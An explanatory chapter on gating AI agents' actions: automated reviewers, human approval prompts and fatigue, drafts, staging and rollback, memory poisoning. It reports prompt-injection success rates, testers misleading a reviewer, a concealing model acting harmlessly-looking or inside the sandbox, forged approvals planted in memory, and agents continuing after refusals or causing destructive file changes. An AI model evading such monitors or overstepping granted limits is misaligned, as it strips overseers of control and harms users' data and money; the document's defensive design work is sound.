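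*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user, so people faced three interruptions instead of 720. In a separate sample of requests that users had approved, the reviewer approved 99.1%. The reviewer therefore rarely blocks actions that users would allow, but this rate is weak evidence of safety because users approve nearly everything.

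The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Its 9.7% miss rate and auto mode's 17% don't show which product is better, because the reviewer was tested on invented cases and auto mode on real ones. Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and that a model hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

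Trajectory Labs, a testing company working for Anthropic, ran the two products on the same 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of this gap comes from the agents themselves. With no gate, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while auto mode had almost none to stop. The test does not show whether it is safer to withhold tool results from the judge, as auto mode does, or to include them.

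### An intent check for the order desk

A developer using Claude Code usually has authority over the files, so an explicit request can reasonably override a soft denial. A customer has no such authority over the shop's money, so the gate should still block a £500 refund on a £48 lamp, however clearly the customer asks for it. On the order desk, the intent check should therefore be able to block a write that the written rules allow, but never allow one that they block.

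The judge would read the customer's messages, the proposed call and a few facts that the gate has looked up itself, such as which items are in the order. The gate could also require the judge to quote the customer's words that authorize the write. A simple program can confirm that the quotation appears in the customer's messages. If the judge cannot supply one, the gate returns the proposal to the agent. The judge might still misread a genuine quotation, so the gate should send the proposal to staff when the words are vague or the sum is large. A member of staff who sees "I'd like a new lamp" next to a £28 refund should spot the mistake quickly.

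## Asking a person to approve a write

A person can bring knowledge and authority that neither code nor a model has, but only if requests are infrequent enough and contain enough information for them to judge. A staff member who is asked to approve one doubtful refund in an afternoon will probably read the request, but by the sixtieth they may click "approve" without reading.

### Which writes should go to a person

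Suppose the order desk's agent proposes 400 writes a day. At 30 seconds each, someone would spend three hours and twenty minutes approving them and would check few of them properly. If the gate sends only eight of them to a person, that person can spend ten minutes on each and finish in under an hour and a half.

A write in the critical tier is worth a person's time to review. A lesser write may be too, if the decision depends on something the gate cannot look up, such as whether a photograph of a cracked lamp is convincing. In both cases, the reviewer must be able to tell a good write from a bad one. If nobody on the desk could judge a change to the payment settings, their approval would not make the change any safer, and the shop should block it in code.

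### What the request should show

Suppose Priya, who leads the support team, tells the agent to close old tickets where the customer never replied. The agent calls the bulk closure tool, and the gate asks Priya to approve the call. A poor request would show her only this, above a Yes and a No button:

`close_tickets(status="waiting", updated_before="2026-10-01")`

Priya can't tell from this how many tickets will close or what the customers will receive. The agent has also used the date staff last updated each ticket, which doesn't show whether the customer replied. She would have to notice that from the name of an argument. A good request for the same call would look more like this.

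| Part of the request | What Priya sees |
|---|---|
| Change | 212 tickets go from "waiting for customer" to "closed", with a link to the full list |
| Instruction | Her own words: "close the old ones where the customer never replied" |
| Reach | 212 customers, each of whom will get an automatic email |
| Undoing it | Staff can reopen tickets at about a minute each, or three and a half hours for all of them; nobody can recall the emails |
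| Reason for holding it | Bulk closure is in the critical tier, and 9 of these customers did reply |
| Choices | Close the other 203, close all 212, or close none |

The nine replies matter most, so the gate should list them first. For an edit to a text, such as the agent's reply guidelines, the request should include a diff that shows the removed and added lines. For a changed record, it should show the old value beside the new one.

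As with refund totals, the gate has to take these facts from the shop's records, because an agent that had misunderstood Priya would describe the closure as what she asked for.

Approval requests that show only a command have contributed to losses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. In 80, including some of the 31, the user had let the agent act without prompts, accepting the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

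A gate can show the effects of a shell command by first running it in an isolated copy, as Wu and colleagues did. The raw record of a run is far too long to read, so their system keeps only the events that matter. In one case it reduced 165 KB to 3.4 KB, and the shorter record still showed that a script for checking dependencies had read a file of passwords and tried to open network connections. They wrote these reports for a model and did not test them on people.

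For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 69.2% were less willing to approve a deletion than other requests, and 67.3% were less willing to approve an action that did not fit the task. The researchers recommend that a request state whether the user can reverse the action and how. This advice is based on what people said they do, and the study did not measure whether such requests lead to better decisions.

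A refusal can also be ambiguous. One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If Priya chooses "close none" and the agent also has a tool for closing single tickets, it might close the same 212 tickets one by one. The gate could include a further option, "and don't close them any other way", and enforce it for the rest of the task.

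### A small implementation: datasette-agent

The programmer Simon Willison added approvals to datasette-agent, his agent for working with databases, in two releases in June 2026. In the first, Willison (2026) gave tools a function called `ask_user()`.

1. The tool calls the function with a question.
2. The agent's turn stops, and the program saves the question in its own database, so that it survives a restart of the server.
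3. The user answers in a form in the chat.
4. The tool runs again from its first line, this time with the saved answer.

The tool restarts from the beginning, so it would repeat any write it made before asking for approval. The release notes therefore tell developers to have the tool ask before it makes any change.

The later release added a tool for writing to a database. In an example from *datasette-agent 0.3a0* (Willison, 2026), the user tells the agent about four pelicans flying over the harbour, and the agent proposes adding the sighting to a table. The approval card shows the SQL statement, the values to insert, the database and table, and the permissions the statement requires. It also includes a warning that if one statement in a batch fails, the later ones will not run.

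The card is a nearly complete request for an insertion, since the values are the whole change. It would be less informative for a deletion, because it would show the condition that selects the rows, but the published version has no field for how many rows match. A builder could add the count by running a SELECT with the same condition before asking for approval.

The terminal version has an option, `--yes`, that automatically answers yes to every question, and another, `--unsafe`, that also runs the agent as the root user. Both options are convenient on a scratch database, but on the shop's live records they would remove the gate.

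### A test with 1,053 paid testers

The largest test of people approving an agent's actions comes from Anthropic, which published it in August 2026 to support making auto mode the default in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and had them work in a coding environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

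The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the remaining cells of this table follow from its totals.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. Having testers review every command the classifier allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

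Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when to make the swap. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers missed about 83% of the commands even early in a session.

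The setting may have made people less careful than they would be at work. The testers had no code of their own to lose and knew less about what was normal for the project. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. That is a reasonable policy, but following it here would have counted as a failure. Knowing that they were being evaluated may instead have made the testers more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, and it did not publish how many harmless prompts the testers refused. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether the testers judged the prompts poorly or were in the habit of approving them all.

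Sampling error is about two percentage points either way, and these objections seem unlikely to account for the whole 75-point gap on commands of this kind. But they are a good reason not to treat 13.6% as the rate at which developers catch dangerous commands in their own projects. The classifier's 89% doesn't generalize either, because these commands were clearly dangerous and auto mode did far worse when Ji and colleagues tested it on requests with an unclear scope.

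### What real sessions add

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless. The rate becomes worrying when combined with the testers' results, or with what people say about themselves. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and not reading anything.

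By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently pay attention to them. But a developer may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the figure does not show that users catch dangerous plans.

To compare actual harm, Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to data analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action rated 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every level of severity.

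These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show how common serious cases are across all sessions. Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates. If, for illustration, the safety systems flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, the published percentages would mean about six serious cases in manual mode and about seven in auto mode. Auto mode would then have more serious cases per session, despite its lower published percentage. The grader was also a model, and Anthropic does not report how often people agreed with it.

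Users also chose their mode, since auto mode was still optional in those months. Someone working on a live database might well have stayed with manual approval out of caution, and a mistake there would do more damage than the same mistake in a test project.

Commands could also run in manual sessions without a person seeing them. In June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these were broad rules of the kind that auto mode suspends. Some of the harm in manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that nobody reviewed. The comparison is useful to a company choosing a default because it reflects how users actually behave, but it is weak evidence about how well people judge the commands they read.

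There is still a strong case for replacing routine approval prompts with automatic checks. The experiment, the survey and the damage reports all support this, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start in a mode that skips the prompts. For many users, the realistic alternative to an automatic check is no check. But this evidence doesn't show that a person would do as badly when given one well-prepared request about the live database. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

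### How well people do with time and information

Some smaller academic studies come closer to careful review, with mixed results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and payments. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Each approval request described the action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount.

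| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model first, then the person on doubtful actions | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The person's own rules, set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

People who approved or refused every action stopped about three in five of the unrequested ones, taking roughly eight seconds per decision. That is much better than 13.6%, but the two studies differed in too many ways to attribute the gap to a single cause. Yan's sessions were short, the descriptions were readable, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused.

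Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not help people catch unrequested actions. The model passed all seven of these actions to them, but they approved them slightly more often than people who had to decide on every action. The session was short, so there may have been little fatigue to relieve.

Participants seem to have judged actions more by whether they looked harmful than by whether anyone had asked for them. Of those who saw every action, 88.2% approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only 20.6% approved a public post about the trip. On the order desk, a reviewer would probably also approve a helpful-looking email that no customer had asked for, so the approval request should quote the instruction.

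The weakest protection came from people's own rules. They could set "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When asked, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions. Yan concludes that "ask" only postpones the decision and so is not a neutral compromise. Every attempt to read private data in this simulation was unrequested, so "never" would not have blocked any requested action, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". The approval rate is limited evidence because it covers only the actions that people had chosen to be asked about. Even so, it is a further reason for the shop to switch off the customer-deletion tool instead of relying on someone to refuse each time.

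More time helps people review an agent's work, but it does not make them reliable. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the available checks did not reveal. The instructions warned that passing the checks guaranteed little, and participants could read the code, test it and question the agent for as long as they liked. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects.

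They were also confident when they were wrong, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses. Yan's participants also reported high control under all three arrangements, so an organization can't find out whether its reviews work by asking the reviewers. Time was a better sign, as participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. Skill mattered too, with the seven advanced programmers fixing 57.1% of the defects and the six beginners 16.7%.

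A visible failure seems to sharpen attention only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that a general warning to be careful will wear off, and that the gate should mark the specific problem in the request where it occurs, as with Priya's nine replies.

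Participants fixed 27.8% of hidden defects in the first half of the session and 51.4% in the second, after Dissanayake and colleagues had shown them how their first three solutions turned out. Practice may account for some of this, but telling staff which of their approvals later caused trouble takes little effort and might help.

Attentive supervision can work in other settings. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people overseeing an agent that operates websites, some of which used manipulative designs such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these designs when supervising the agent, often because they stopped it as soon as it did something unexpected. But eight participants described switching between one panel showing the agent's plan and another showing its live actions, which often made them miss actions, so an approval request should put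 everything the person needs on one screen.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Experienced users tend to move away from approving each action. In a February 2026 Anthropic study, new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with about 5% for new users. On complex tasks, the agent paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

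These users may have learned to watch for trouble and step in when they see it. But users who approve every action have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next request, so leaving that mode would by itself produce some increase in interruptions. The figures also compare newcomers with people who kept using the product. In text that appears in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default setting, so part of the trend may be users adjusting the product to their preferences.

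Interrupting an agent is useful on long tasks where mistakes build up slowly, but it cannot replace a gate for writes that take effect immediately. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and a user watching it would have had little chance to stop it.

### Designing for fewer, better decisions

Approving a plan before the agent starts can reduce the number of requests. Priya could approve a plan to find tickets with no customer reply for 30 days, leave out any with an open refund, and close the rest without sending emails. She would probably have corrected the agent's test for old tickets at that point. Her approval covers only that plan, so the gate still has to compare the final list of tickets with the plan and send her another request if they differ.

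Users seem to like such intermediate decisions. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people from a university community tried different ways of confirming an agent's work on three types of task. According to a summary by Salerno and colleagues, the participants preferred to confirm at several points during the task, because an early error can otherwise spread through the rest of it. This finding is about preference in sessions of about 15 minutes, so the shop would still need to check whether its staff catch more mistakes.

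Combining many small requests into one batch saves time but can hide a bad write among good ones. A batch should therefore contain only one kind of write, list the unusual cases first, and let the reviewer remove items without rejecting the rest. For example, ten refunds for the same faulty lamp would make a good batch, but ten unrelated refunds would be harder to review together than separately because each needs its own evidence.

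For a few writes, the shop might require a second approver. The benefit depends on how well each person reviews. Two people who each caught 13.6% of bad writes would together catch about 25%, and two who each caught 60% would together catch 84%. These figures assume that the two people's mistakes are independent, which is optimistic because a confusing request can mislead both of them. The second person should at least decide without seeing the first person's answer. One person could also compare the write with the customer's messages while the other checks the affected records.

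Finally, the gate needs a rule for when nobody answers. Most writes should not go ahead without an answer. datasette-agent, for example, leaves the agent's turn suspended while a question is unanswered. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown after which the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it. A countdown could work for an internal note but not for a refund, because a person who doesn't answer may just be away.

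Failing to approve a write in time can also cause harm. If a change to a customer's delivery address is still waiting for approval when the van leaves, the parcel goes to the old address. The gate should show the deadline in the approval request and, if the first approver hasn't answered, pass the request to a colleague before that deadline. If nobody responds, the safest default is to keep the parcel in the warehouse until someone does.

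## Holding writes as drafts and undoing them

An agent can keep working while a write waits for review. The gate can hold the write as a draft, like the apology in the order desk's outbox, or the agent can make its changes on a private copy of the data, and someone can decide later whether to apply them to the original. In both cases, nothing needs to be undone if the reviewer rejects the write.

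### Drafts and copies in everyday tools

A coding agent can hold its edits as a draft the way software developers already do, by putting them on a branch and opening a pull request. The main version of the code stays the same until someone merges the edits. However, opening a pull request often starts automated tests, and if those tests can reach live systems, the agent's code could do damage before anyone has reviewed it.

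Many document editors let people suggest an edit, which appears as marked text until the document's owner accepts or rejects it. This would suit the order desk's reply guidelines, as long as the agent reads only the accepted text.

A database transaction groups several statements so that either all of them take effect or none do. A gate can run an agent's UPDATE inside a transaction, count the rows it changed, and cancel the transaction if there are too many. This works for checks that take seconds, but a transaction left open overnight for a reviewer can lock the changed rows and hold up everyone else who needs to edit them. For longer reviews, some database services offer branches, which are copies that share all unchanged data with the original. Staff can inspect a bulk change on a branch, but merging it back is harder than merging code because the live database has taken in new data,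 such as orders, in the meantime. It is usually simpler to discard the branch and run the approved statements on the live data.

Working on a copy suits tasks in which each step builds on the last, because the agent can see and test its changes. If a change is held as a draft, the agent's next lookup still returns the old record.

### Staging file changes with YoloFS

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the study of 290 damage reports, also presents YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% described harm that was not fully reversible, and another 29% described a recovery that took substantial effort.

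YoloFS handles an agent's work in four steps.

1. The agent's commands run inside YoloFS, so every change to a file passes through it.
2. When a command changes a file, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and changes the copy. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS only marks it as absent. The agent sees the new version, while the originals stay as they were.
3. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot.
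4. At the end of the session, the user reviews the combined changes and commits them, discards them or leaves them for later. The agent cannot commit its own changes.

The second step is a form of copy-on-write, in which a system shares the original data and copies only what changes. Linux's OverlayFS also does this, but it keeps one combined set of changes and cannot easily undo a single command. Git records separate steps, but it misses files outside the project and files the user has told it to ignore, and an agent can delete its history.

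The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in the eleventh. With YoloFS, the agent noticed the damage and undid it in eight tasks, but accepted the changes as part of the job in the other three. In one of those three, an installation script overwrote the project's settings and its `.env` file.

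YoloFS still held those three sets of changes for review, so the original files were safe in all 11 tasks. The test had no human reviewers, and a user might have accepted the changes for the same reason the agent did. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made an unexpected deletion easy to notice. The agent's recovery rate of eight in 11 could therefore be lower on a large project, where a single build may change hundreds of files.

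YoloFS added little overhead. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded in 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it, and it needed the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, down from 0.9. Reading and writing speeds stayed within about 2% of the ordinary file system's. The speed test used a file already in the staging store, so it would not include the time to make the first copy.

Other systems take snapshots of the agent's whole sandbox, and how much this slows the agent depends heavily on the method. *Planarian* (2026) compares its own method with full snapshots, taking a snapshot after every tool call. On nine system-administration tasks, Planarian's method added 1% to the running time, while full snapshots added 20%. On 16 build and configuration tasks, Planarian's method added under 3% and full snapshots added 59%. Planarian's snapshots are quick enough to finish while the model generates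 its next step, so the agent seldom waits for them.

Restoring only the files can leave the sandbox in an inconsistent state. *DeltaBox* (2026) explains that a running program still holds in memory file contents that no longer exist on disk. For example, a test server might keep using settings that the rollback removed. A sandbox should therefore restore running programs along with the files, or at least restart them.

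### OpenPort's draft-first writes

File staging does not help the order desk much, because its agent changes records in other systems. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a standard way for a gateway to handle such writes and comes with a small working implementation. It makes every write a draft unless an administrator has switched on automatic execution for a limited time.

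When an agent submits a write, the gateway handles it as follows.

1. It checks the agent's credential, its permissions and the policy. If any check fails, it returns an error and creates no draft.
2. If the agent did not ask for immediate execution, the gateway saves a draft.
3. If the agent did ask, the gateway checks that automatic execution is on for this tool and that the time limit has not passed. If the administrator has listed particular tools, this one must be on the list.
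4. A high-risk write also needs a written justification. The administrator can require further safeguards, such as a preflight, which is an earlier request that works out what the write would affect.
5. If the write meets every condition, the gateway runs it. Otherwise it saves a draft and returns a code that gives the reason, such as an expired time limit.

Suppose the shop recalls a faulty lamp and expects a rush of refunds. An administrator could allow automatic refunds until 6 p.m., when the permission would expire without anyone having to switch it off. A refund request at 6.05 would become a draft and wait for staff, and the agent would not need to submit it again.

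Staff approve or reject drafts through a separate interface, and the agent's credentials must not be enough to approve a high-risk write. Each draft should record the permissions and settings in force when the agent made the request, so reviewers can see what the gateway would have allowed at the time.

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Draft | Waiting for a decision; nothing has changed |
| Confirmed | Approved for execution |
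| Canceled | Rejected by staff |
| Failed | The gateway tried to run the write and it did not work |

A write can be "confirmed" without having succeeded, so an agent should look for the separate record of a refund's execution before telling the customer about it.

The published evaluation only tests the software. Version 0.1.0 of the implementation passed 20 unit tests, including tests of creating and approving drafts, and a conformance check of six required endpoints. None of 80 malformed requests caused a server error. Several promised features, including safe handling of repeated requests and complete audit records, had no dedicated test yet. Zhu and colleagues did not run agents on tasks, so the evaluation does not measure how many harmful writes the drafts would stop, how much useful work they would delay or how long they would wait for review.

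The OpenPort paper does not claim that its implementation is ready for live use. The implementation keeps drafts in memory by default, so a restart would lose them. Builders can still borrow from OpenPort's detailed design, and its main idea of turning a refused execution into a draft seems sound for writes that can wait.

### Undoing a write after it has taken effect

Some wrong writes will go through, either unreviewed or carelessly approved. The shop can then respond in three ways.

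- **Restoring a snapshot** returns a whole system to an earlier state. Nobody needs to know exactly what the agent did, but the restoration also removes everyone else's changes. Restoring last night's copy of the shop's database would fix one bad address and lose every order placed today.
- **An inverse operation** reverses one write and leaves the rest alone, such as putting the old address back. The gate has to save the old value before the write. It should also check that nobody has edited the record since, because otherwise the undo could erase a customer's own correction.
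- **A compensating action** is a new write that makes up for one that nothing can reverse, such as an email correcting an earlier email.

| Write on the order desk | How to undo it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Add an internal note | Delete the note | Anything staff did because of it |
| Change a delivery address | Put the old address back before the parcel leaves | If the parcel has left, a delivery to the wrong address |
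| Cancel an order | Enter it again at the old price while stock lasts | The cancellation email |
| Close tickets in bulk | Reopen the tickets on a list the gate saved | An automatic email to each customer |
| Edit the reply guidelines | Restore the previous version | Replies the agent sent under the bad version |
| Delete a customer | Restore the record from a backup, if there is one | Gaps for anything newer than the backup |
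| Issue a refund | No dependable inverse; ask the customer to pay again | A loss if the customer declines |
| Send an email | No inverse; send a correction | The customer's knowledge of the first email |

Several rows depend on a record from before the write, which must be stored where the agent's credentials cannot reach it, unlike PocketOS's volume backups. The shop can also make some writes easier to undo, for example by hiding a deleted customer record for a week before erasing it.

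An email cannot be undone once it is sent. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a sandbox that takes file snapshots and slows the agent by 14.5%, but acknowledges that file snapshots cannot undo a web request. It suggests that a sandbox would need an inverse for every outside operation it permits. Renting a server has an inverse, because the sandbox could shut the server down, but sending an email does not.

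The remaining option is to delay such writes until the rest of the task is ready. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's whole task as one transaction. Local changes go into a temporary copy, and messages and other outside effects wait in an outbox. At the end, Cordon checks everything together, including which earlier results each message came from. It then either commits the changes and releases the outbox, or discards both. Like AGATE, it is meant to catch leaks made up of routine steps, such as a message to colleagues that summarises logs containing a secret key.

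In 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped every forbidden effect before it happened, while a set of checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14. Even if those workflows were typical, 45 cases are too few to rule out a real miss rate of about 6%. Chen and colleagues tested rollback on only five prepared sequences. It took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and all 15 checks of whether the agent could resume its work passed. They also report shorter task times, but that comparison leaves out time spent waiting for approval, which could be the largest delay on the order desk. Once Cordon has released a message, it can only record the release and support a compensating action.

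### A save that staff can roll back

Cloudflare's tutorial *Human-in-the-loop knowledge base updates* combines approval of writes with an operation that undoes them. Its agent searches a collection of documents and adds new ones. The model writes a short program that calls two tools, `search` and `saveDocument`.

1. The program searches for existing documents on the topic. This is a read, so it runs at once.
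2. If the search finds nothing, the program calls `saveDocument`. The system records the call and pauses before uploading anything.
3. A person sees the document's name and text and decides. If they reject it, the program ends without saving.
4. If they approve it, the system runs the program again from the start. Calls that finished earlier return their recorded results without running again, and then the save goes through.
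5. If the document later proves wrong, the person can roll back the save. The system runs the tool's `revert` function, which uses the identifier from the upload to delete the document.

The recorded results prevent the repeated writes that developers using datasette-agent have to guard against themselves.

The developer has to write a `revert` function for each tool. Deleting the upload is enough when the tool only adds documents, but a tool that replaced a document would also have to save the old text. Reverting cannot correct answers that someone has already based on the bad document. The tutorial's code does not check who calls the approval function, so a shop that copied it would need to add a staff login.

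### Memory and instruction files

An agent's persistent memory is text that the harness stores in one session and gives to the model in later ones. Instruction files, such as the order desk's reply guidelines, also affect later sessions. A false entry in either can affect every session that reads it, and deleting the entry does not reverse the writes the agent made because of it. Edits to memory and instruction files are therefore worth reviewing before they take effect, even when they are easy to undo.

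Zhang and colleagues built a test in which a memory file contains a supposed lasting approval from the user for refunds. An agent that relies on this entry will pay two refunds without asking anyone. In another test, run without their AGATE gate, they asked agents to merge events from an outside file into a session history. The file contained a forged approval, and agents in both harnesses tried to copy it into the history, where a later session might have treated it as genuine.

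When an agent tries to edit a protected memory file, AGATE denies the write and stores the proposed text as a draft, which a person can later move into the real file. This covers only the editing tools that AGATE supports, so an agent with a shell could change the same file with a command. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the memory drafts separately, so there is no evidence yet of how many bad entries the drafts would catch or how much review they would require.

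*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a common format for memory operations that works with five existing storage systems. When an agent wants to add, delete or merge entries, memorywire can show a reviewer how the proposal differs from what the memory already contains. A new entry that needs approval goes into storage with a marker that hides it from the agent's searches. The reviewer can approve it, reject it or merge it with an existing entry. If the order-desk agent wanted to remember that a customer may have refunds without returning anything, the reviewer would see this next to the existing entry, which says that the customer received one such refund.

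A builder should be careful with two of memorywire's settings. The agent can request approval through a field in its own call, but that field is off by default, so the shop should write a policy rule that applies whatever the agent puts there. The reference interface can also be set to approve a pattern automatically after the reviewer has made the same decision several times. An attacker might exploit this by sending a series of harmless entries before a harmful one that looks similar.

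Munirathinam ran 16 conformance tests on each of the five storage systems. Of the 80 results, 68 were passes and 12 were skipped because of known limits in the storage systems. All five systems passed the test of pending entries. With 100 stored facts, saving an entry took a median of 37.8 milliseconds and a search took 40.6. These figures show that the software works and is fast, but he did not report a study of whether reviewers notice bad entries.

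He did measure how well a store can recover after bad entries have got in. The test planted 30 of them, ran a cleanup procedure and scored the result from 0 to 1 with this formula:

**RC = [2 × ER × UR / (ER + UR)] × RR**

ER measures how completely the cleanup removed the bad entries, UR how much useful memory it kept, and RR how well it prevented the bad entries from coming back. Doing nothing and erasing the whole memory both score zero. The best of seven procedures deleted every entry from an untrusted source and scored 0.64. A detector that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, because the bad entries read like ordinary facts. No automatic procedure could remove a harmful instruction from an otherwise true entry without losing the true part.

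Munirathinam developed this test himself and it has only 30 entries, but few other measurements exist. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, found rollback in only 27 of 435 works and none that measured recovery. The result also suggests an easy precaution for the order desk, which is to have the gate record where each memory entry came from so that staff can later find everything that originated in one customer's messages.

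### What drafts and copies cost

Drafts go out of date. A refund that was correct on Monday may be wrong by Thursday if the customer has since returned the lamp for a replacement. OpenPort has no state for an expired draft, so a shop would need to add one or cancel old drafts itself. Cloudflare's recorded results can cause a similar problem. If someone else adds a document on the same topic while the save waits for approval, the program still uses its old search result and creates a duplicate. A gate can catch many such cases by checking the current records just before it commits the write.

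Two drafts can also conflict. If two agents edit the same sentence of the reply guidelines, version control will usually flag the conflict so that a person can choose between the edits. It won't flag a contradiction between separate paragraphs, such as one draft setting a 60-day limit on returns in the second paragraph and another setting a 30-day limit in the ninth. Whoever approves the later draft should therefore read the guidelines with both changes in place.

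Later steps may depend on a write that has not happened yet. Suppose the agent drafts a £28 refund and then emails the customer that the money is on its way. If staff reject the refund, the email is false. The gate could hold the email until the refund goes through, as Cordon's outbox would, and discard it if staff reject the refund. The agent also needs to be told that the refund is only a draft, or it may find no refund in the payment records and request another. Some work cannot continue from a draft. If the agent needs a carrier's tracking number to finish a reply, it has to wait for the real booking.

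Finally, a person still has to read the drafts, and staff may approve a long queue of mostly harmless ones as carelessly as they would a stream of prompts. If the order desk produced 60 drafts a day and staff cleared 50, 50 would be waiting after five days, some of them for customers who had written in again and prompted another draft. A faulty agent could fill the queue much faster. OpenPort's implementation accepts up to 240 requests a minute from one credential and address, and each could become a draft. The gate should limit how many drafts an agent may have waiting and refuse new ones once it reaches that limit. The shop should also use drafts only for writes that can safely wait, such as an apology or a change to the guidelines, and not for an address change on the morning of dispatch.

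## Making sure the write carried out is the write approved

Suppose ticket 42 on the order desk is a complaint about a cracked lamp. The ticketing system gives each ticket a version number and raises it by one every time someone edits the ticket. At 10:00 the agent reads the ticket at version 7 and proposes marking it "resolved". Priya approves the change at 10:05, but the agent is busy and the update doesn't reach the ticketing system until 10:20. Three things could go wrong in those 15 minutes.

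- **The request changes.** The agent mixes up two customers and sends the update for ticket 99.
- **The record changes.** The customer writes that the replacement is cracked too, which moves the ticket to version 8.
- **The approval lapses.** The customer phones Priya, and she withdraws her approval. Nobody has edited the ticket, so it is still at version 7.

Security researchers call the gap between approving a write and carrying it out the gap between time of check and time of use. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied it in language model agents with a set of 66 tasks. Combining three countermeasures, including rewritten prompts and monitoring for changes, cut the vulnerabilities in the agents' runs only from 12% to 8%. A survey of security for coding agents, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), found only two papers devoted to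 the problem.

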